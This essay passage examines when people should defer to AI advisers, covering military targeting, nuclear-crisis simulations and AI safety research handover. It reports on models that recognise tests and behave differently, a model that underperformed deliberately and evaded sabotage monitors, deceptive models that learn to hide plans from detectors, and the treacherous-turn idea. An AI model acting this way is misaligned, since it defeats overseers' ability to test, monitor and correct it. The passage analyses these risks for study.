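Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to this kind of advice. They showed aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked whether each was friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds and couldn't see all the aircraft's features clearly. In most rounds they then got a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made its suggestion right or wrong at random.

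In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the people who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people who knew a little more and 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as evidence that automation bias peaks among people who know something about AI but not enough to see its limits.

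The result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Changing an answer to follow correct advice isn't a bias, and someone who knows a lot about AI could be wrong to ignore that advice. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of cases and civilians in 9.0%. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8% and 18%. Cadets did better in practice rounds, but the difference in switching remained after allowing for this.

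The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to civilians. We would want officers to take testing into account, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were trusting an uninformative label. Officers who have learned to ask whether a system has passed its tests still need someone to make sure the tests are relevant and honestly conducted.

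Cadets seemed just as likely as civilians to reject correct advice: cadets did so in about 44% of cases and civilians in about 45%. These figures are probably too high. The number of cases is about what we would expect if the researchers included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept her answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

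The comparison has other limits. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used AI. Training may explain why the cadets did better, but so may West Point's selection of its students. Neither group had to make decisions after days without sleep or just after losing friends, as commanders in war may have to.

### Should a commander ask a language model what to do?

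Language models raise a different problem from target recognition systems because they can recommend whole strategies. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run eight fictional countries that could negotiate, trade, arm or attack, and several models tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario strongly affected their choices. The models in both studies are now old, and the scenarios were simple.

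In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action, and then secretly chose its actual action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

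Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. According to Payne's main results, only Gemini chose it deliberately, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games and lost to every other model it played. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. Payne points out that the deadlines came with different stories, so he can't be sure that time pressure alone caused the change.

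These results are a poor guide to how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. The models played leaders instead of advising them, and the game would have a winner. Payne gave the leaders personalities, and the leader of one of the two states liked taking risks. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all the simulations were in English. A model that plays a ruthless president in a game might still give a real president cautious advice, and newer models may behave differently.

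These findings are more useful as a warning about testing. An army that tested GPT-5.2 only in exercises without a deadline might conclude that the model was too passive, and then get very different advice in a crisis with a deadline. A staff that asks a model only for its best recommendation may also never hear about a possible concession, so it should ask which options the model rejected and why.

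The simulation also gives commanders a reason to read a model's analysis and not just its conclusion. In one game, Gemini's analysis included a warning that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but its final prediction was only another threat. The opponent then launched a nuclear attack. A human commander could have used the warning to prepare for the attack, but would have missed it by reading only the prediction.

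### Does faster targeting lead to fewer mistakes?

Speed is the main reason armies give for using these systems. If a rocket launcher will move in ten minutes, even a perfect answer is useless if it takes an hour. Kahn and colleagues report that, with Maven, twenty people in an American corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly took minutes to give senior commanders information that used to take hours or days.

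How far an officer should defer to the system also depends on how tired she is. Suppose she misidentifies 3% of targets when rested and 9% after 20 hours on duty, while the system misidentifies 5%. If she has to rely on one or the other, she should trust herself when rested and the system when exhausted. But she is least likely to notice a fault in the system when she is exhausted. That is a reason to let the system warn her against a strike, and to bring in a rested colleague before she approves one.

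Terrill reports that defence officials claim to have used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. Each target may have had more than three minutes of thought, because teams can work in parallel and planners could have chosen many targets before the war. Checking each target for two hours would take about 83 people working 12-hour shifts, while twenty people working the same shifts would have less than half an hour per target. Armies can use the time that AI saves to check targets more carefully, or to employ fewer people and strike more often, and the effect on civilians depends on which they choose.

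The number of wrong strikes can also rise despite better accuracy if the army strikes more often. Suppose a system reduces the share of strikes that hit the wrong target from 10% to 6%, but the army goes from 100 strikes a week to 500. The number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to 30 a week. An officer who compares herself with the system one target at a time would notice the better accuracy but miss this increase.

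Evidence from real operations is scarce. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased, and it found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This counts against assuming that better software has already made war safer for civilians, but it doesn't show that the AI caused the increase, since the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change at the same time.

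#### What if the enemy knows about the system?

Enemies try to fool targeting systems, a problem doctors don't face when they use AI to detect tumours. Fighters who learn that a system relies on phone records can leave their phones at home or swap them with civilians. If this cut the detection rate in the earlier example from 90% to 45%, the share of marked people who are fighters would fall from 22% to 12%, even if the system marked no more civilians than before. Swapped phones would lower that share further by causing more civilians to be marked.

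A test on last year's data can't detect this kind of change. To detect it, an army would have to keep checking what its strikes hit, which is hard in territory it doesn't control. Until it can do that, a commander should trust a system less the longer the enemy has had to adapt to it, and give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as several different sensors tracking the same launcher. The enemy can fool people too, but the same tricks may not work on both people and the system, so an officer who looks at the evidence herself still provides some protection.

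### Who is responsible for a strike?

An officer can't pass responsibility to Maven any more than a driver can pass it to a GPS. But if her superiors order her to approve whatever the system scores above a certain threshold, she is deferring to them as well as to the system. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if soldiers trust an algorithm too much because they are following standing procedures, the fault lies with the organisation and not with a biased operator. The officer must still refuse a clearly unlawful order, but with only 20 seconds to decide, she may have no way of knowing that it is unlawful.

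Deferring to an AI system can leave nobody to punish when it misidentifies a target. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an officer who honestly believed the identification may not be guilty. Her commander can say that he relied on the system's tests, and the developer can say that a soldier made the decision. The state is still responsible for what its forces do, but it can pay compensation without any individual having to explain the deaths. A chain of people who each assume that someone else has checked the target may also be less safe than a single careful officer.

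Official policy mostly calls for human judgement without specifying how much. A 2023 US Defense Department directive, which Kahn and colleagues cite as the national policy on oversight, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It concerns autonomous weapons, so software that only suggests targets to a person seems to fall largely outside it. An American-led declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls on states to train personnel to understand the limits of these systems and reduce automation bias. The cadets' results suggest that such training may help, but officers still need enough time to apply it.

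The ICRC accepts that decision support systems can help commanders find information that protects civilians, but argues that they should support human judgement, not replace it. It has also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Lavender, as +972's sources describe it, would probably fall outside such a ban, because an officer approved each strike. A duty to keep a human in the process therefore needs to specify what that person must know and how much time she must have to decide.

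American military use of AI has spread quickly. In October 2026 the Marine Corps gave all its commands access to Maven, and the Pentagon's central AI portal recently added models from OpenAI and xAI to Google's Gemini. According to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026), Maven was also used in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an operation central to a legal dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's rules prohibit the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. Officials accused the company of triggering its model's safeguards and endangering the operation. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, though a San Francisco court had sided with the company a month earlier.

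A supplier's rules are one way a system's aims can differ from a commander's. An open refusal is easier for her to handle than a recommendation the supplier has quietly influenced, because after a refusal she knows she needs another source of advice. Il Foglio also reports that the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic with OpenAI. The new model needs its own tests, under the deadlines and deception it would face in a war.

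## Should people defer more as AI advisers surpass those who check them?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a "principle of epistemic deference" to a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly outperforms humans at almost every intellectual task. He argues that we should defer to such a system's opinion "whenever feasible" because its beliefs would probably be more accurate than ours on most topics.

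The principle mentions only opinions, but Bostrom applies it to the practical question of what goals people should give a superintelligence. He points out that people can be mistaken about their wishes, their interests and morality. Past societies accepted slavery, and we probably have moral blind spots too, so a fixed list of goals could make our mistakes permanent. Bostrom therefore suggests delegating some of the work of choosing values to the system. One version is "coherent extrapolated volition", the subject of *Superintelligence 23*, part of an online reading group on the book. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, then act on that.

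A principle about opinions leads this far because it applies to every part of a recommendation. In the earlier example, the surgeon supplied the 90% chance of a cure and the singer supplied the value of -3. If the singer also accepts an adviser's opinion about what that value should be, which options she has, and whether any promise rules one out, she has accepted its view of what she should do. She could still refuse, but she would be acting against her own belief about what is best.

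The principle also assumes that the superintelligence honestly reports its beliefs. When Bostrom discusses which goals to choose, he supposes that people can already install any goals they like. Elsewhere in the book he warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough.

In a 2015 paper in *Minds and Machines*, Danaher compares this warning to sceptical theism, the view that God knows so much more than we do that an evil which looks pointless to us may still have a purpose. Bostrom similarly argues that a superintelligence would so far surpass us that we could not infer good aims from its good behaviour. Critics of sceptical theism say that ruling out such inferences has a serious drawback, and in an outline on the website of the IEET, a technology ethics institute, Danaher argues that Bostrom's position has a similar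 drawback. If good behaviour could never count as evidence of good aims, no amount of testing would justify deferring to any advanced AI.

### What can a track record show?

A track record supports deference only on questions whose answers can be checked. A weather forecaster gets a result every day, but a government that signs a treaty may wait twenty years for the outcome and will never see what would have happened if it had refused. Even a complete history wouldn't settle whether the treaty gave up too much liberty for the security it brought, because that is a question of values.

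Suppose a government asks an AI about ten major decisions, and historians later agree that it was right about eight. An adviser that is right 75% of the time has a 28% chance of that exact record, and one that is right 60% of the time has a 12% chance. The better adviser is only about 2.3 times as likely to produce this record, which could take decades to collect.

Developers can collect longer records by asking shorter questions, but someone still has to recognise the right answers. Suppose human graders are right about 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and an AI is right about 95%, with independent errors. The graders will agree with the AI 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2). A second AI that copied all the graders' answers would get a perfect score despite being right only 80% of the time, so graders with no other way to check the answers will prefer it to the more accurate AI.

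#### The rule of three

Even when people can recognise every failure, a clean record only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If an adviser fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

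A failure rate of 0.3% may still be too high, because an adviser with that rate has a 95% chance of failing at least once in its next 1,000 decisions. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

The rule also requires the trials to resemble real use. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), safety benchmarks rest on a "silent assumption" that behaviour in tests reliably predicts behaviour in deployment. An adviser that behaves well whenever it detects a test would break this assumption. If it gives dangerous advice in 3% of real cases but recognises 99% of tests, it will fail only 0.03% of tests and have a 74% chance of passing 1,000 in a row, although its real failure rate is ten times the supposed limit.

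| Share of tests the adviser recognises | Highest real failure rate that 1,000 clean trials allow |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 100% | No limit |

These figures assume that the adviser never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises every test, running more tests makes no difference.

### Can AI systems tell when people are testing them?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured it by showing twelve models 746 transcripts, some from tests and others from real conversations and coding sessions. They asked each model which kind it was seeing, using the set of questions that got the best results from that model. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89%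 of the time. Guessing would give 50%. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones.

Even imperfect detection of tests could help an adviser that misbehaved only when a conversation looked convincingly real. If the models' ratings follow bell curves with equal spread, a model scoring 89% could choose a cut-off that treats only 1% of tests as real but correctly identifies 28% of real conversations. With the same 1% error rate on tests, a model scoring 76% could identify only 9% of real conversations.

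Li and colleagues measured only what models can recognise, and the evidence on whether models act on it is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that in 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed how often models took covert actions by editing their written reasoning to add or remove thoughts about being in a test. But the same paper cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who made similar edits to the reasoning of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found at most small effects on their answers.

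A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models studied differed between test prompts and real ones. Counting how often models write "this looks like a test" could therefore underestimate how often they recognise one. Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use, as Li and colleagues point out, because it might behave badly in a simulation after recognising that its actions have no consequences.

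Evaluators are already running into this problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. It also describes how Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for, and most customers can't adjust a commercial model's internal activity.

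Another solution is to check a random sample of the advice people receive. The sample comes from real use, so the rule of three applies again. This could work well for an AI that answers thousands of routine medical questions. It wouldn't help with a decision that a government makes only once, because the government would already have acted on the advice by the time anyone found the failure.

### Can people read the adviser's reasoning instead?

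Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of deception, which could reveal bad aims before they cause harm. The usefulness of this monitoring depends on the chain of thought's monitorability, meaning how well a person or another AI can detect misbehaviour by reading it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. According to the company's technical report, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*,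 just telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to write much less.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning inside ordinary text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

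Fewer flags are reassuring only if the monitors catch a similar share of each model's misbehaviour. To use invented numbers, suppose both models misbehave 100 times, but the monitors catch 80 of Sol's cases and 40 of Astra's. Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. Monitors can also see a model's actions, which are harder to hide than its thoughts, but a decline in monitorability still makes it harder to tell whether fewer flags mean better behaviour. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak said that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now", The Stack reports.

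### Does it help if the adviser's reasons are convincing?

Someone who can't check a recommendation directly may ask the adviser to explain it and follow it if the explanation is convincing. This safeguard is weaker when the adviser is very good at persuading people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

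| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have said in their place. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

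AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Participants were poor at telling which persuaders were accurate. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

Suppose a human adviser and a more persuasive AI each have a 50% chance of being right about a decision. The human convinces you 80% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong, so if she convinces you, there is a 73% chance that she is right (0.8 / 1.1). The AI convinces you 95% of the time when it is right and 85% of the time when it is wrong, so if it convinces you, there is only a 53% chance that it is right (0.95 / 1.8). Because the AI is so persuasive even when it is wrong, being convinced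 by it is almost no evidence that it is right.

The AI's record might still give you good reason to believe it, and you can check its claims. But checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take more than an hour, while the conversation itself typically lasted 14 minutes. A long list of reasons can also distract you from the few that matter most to the decision.

These results may overstate the risk from ordinary advice, because the researchers had told the AI to persuade people. An adviser with no such instruction might present both sides. The effects also faded among participants who answered again five to ten months later, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for human persuaders. Waiting before acting on a persuasive conversation may therefore help, although people will also forget good arguments.

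### What does it cost to refuse better advice?

If an AI gives better advice, people who insist on checking everything will make worse decisions, which may harm others, and they will work more slowly. Suppose an AI does in one week a research project that takes people 20 weeks, and human review takes another three. The project is then done five times as fast as before, but a rival that skips the review does it 20 times as fast.

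*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies this argument to managing AI risk itself. As AI systems improve, developers will find it harder to stay competitive without deferring to them. Eventually, people could be approving work they have no time to understand. If AI agents finished 10,000 research tasks a day, a hundred reviewers working eight hours each and spending ten minutes per task could look at fewer than half.

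Waiting for better checks before deferring to an AI can be worth the delay. Suppose deferring on a major strategy gains 10 if the AI is sound and loses 100 if it isn't, and there is a 5% chance that it isn't. Deferring now is worth 4.5 on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100). Suppose also that another year of checking would catch four out of five unsound systems without rejecting any sound ones, but the delay would reduce the gain to 7. Waiting is then worth 5.65 on average (0.95 × 7 − 0.01 × 100), so it is the better choice unless the delay reduces the gain by more than about 4.2.

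If the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 100, deferring now is worth −40.5 and waiting is worth −3.35. Both values are negative, so people should refuse to defer until they have a test that catches at least 87% of unsound systems. High stakes therefore justify waiting only if the wait will produce good enough checks.

Competition can make it better to defer now, even if the AI is no safer. Suppose waiting while a rival goes ahead would cut the gain from 10 to 4. Waiting is then worth only 2.8, so it is better to defer now. If both rivals do this, they get 4.5 each, whereas waiting together would have given them 5.65 each. To wait together, they would need to agree to do so and be able to check that the other is keeping to the agreement.

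Redwood Research says that deferring to AI in a hurry "poses huge risks" and that gaining more time for safety work would be far better. It favours a rushed handover only if nobody can gain that time, so its disagreement with those who would wait is partly about whether governments and companies could slow down.

### When could people hand over safety research or strategy?

Redwood Research's conditions for handing over this work are, in general terms:

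- The AI isn't secretly working against people while pretending to help.
- It roughly matches top human experts in safety research and strategic judgement, including on questions that provide little feedback.
- It applies itself properly to work that nobody can check.
- It keeps these qualities through the equivalent of years or decades of work.
- People can still correct it, and they keep control of long-run questions of value, such as how Earth should be governed.

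The last condition leaves people with decisions that Bostrom would partly delegate. Keeping values separate from strategy could be difficult, since even planning how to reduce AI risk involves trading off present dangers against future ones. Redwood Research also differs from Bostrom on which AI to trust. It recommends handing over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to be deceptive. These first systems would then help decide whether to build and trust better ones. An AI that far surpasses the people checking it might give better advice, but they would have less reason to believe that the advice was better.

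The plan relies on each generation of AI making its successor more trustworthy. If each has a 95% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 60%. If the 5% risk of failure halves with each generation, the chance is about 90%. Redwood Research is fairly confident that AI systems could keep improving in this way, but admits it is unclear how good the first ones would need to be.

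Its post mostly assumes that other work has already dealt with deceptive AI and misleading tests. This is a large assumption. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of such plans, challenges a similar one in the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. Yudkowsky asks how people who can't tell good safety arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. He imagines a foundation that is wrong about when advanced AI will arrive and whose judges always give prizes to reassuring essays. An AI trained on their decisions would learn to reassure them.

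Clymer replied that developers could start with an AI that faithfully imitates a top researcher doing three months of work. Copies of it could build one that imitates six months of work, and so on up to decades. Each step would be small enough for the previous system to check. Another commenter objected that many short stretches of thinking don't add up to a long one, and that a similar experiment had failed. Clymer then said the proposal was only an illustration, and that he expects developers to train AI mostly on tasks with checkable answers. This training might also produce good advice on other questions, but a high score on the checkable tasks wouldn't prove that it had.

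The commenters also disagreed about what to do if a detector catches an AI planning to deceive people. Training the AI until the alarm stops may only teach it to hide the plan. One commenter preferred to discard the model and try a different training method. Suppose 20 of 100 models are deceptive and the detector catches 14 of them. Discarding those 14 leaves 86 models, of which 6, or about 7%, are deceptive. If developers retrain the 14 and they all learn to hide their plans, 20 of the 100 models are still deceptive and the detector no longer catches any. Discarding models is safer, but developers who do it many times could still select the models best at avoiding the detector.

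People could also hand over the work in stages. Redwood Research suggests that if an AI were safe to rely on for everything except strategic choices, people could keep making those choices until a later system was ready. An AI might begin with experiments that another team can repeat, while people decide which risks to take and how long to wait. This would give up some of the speed that makes full deference attractive, and it would work only as long as people could keep up.
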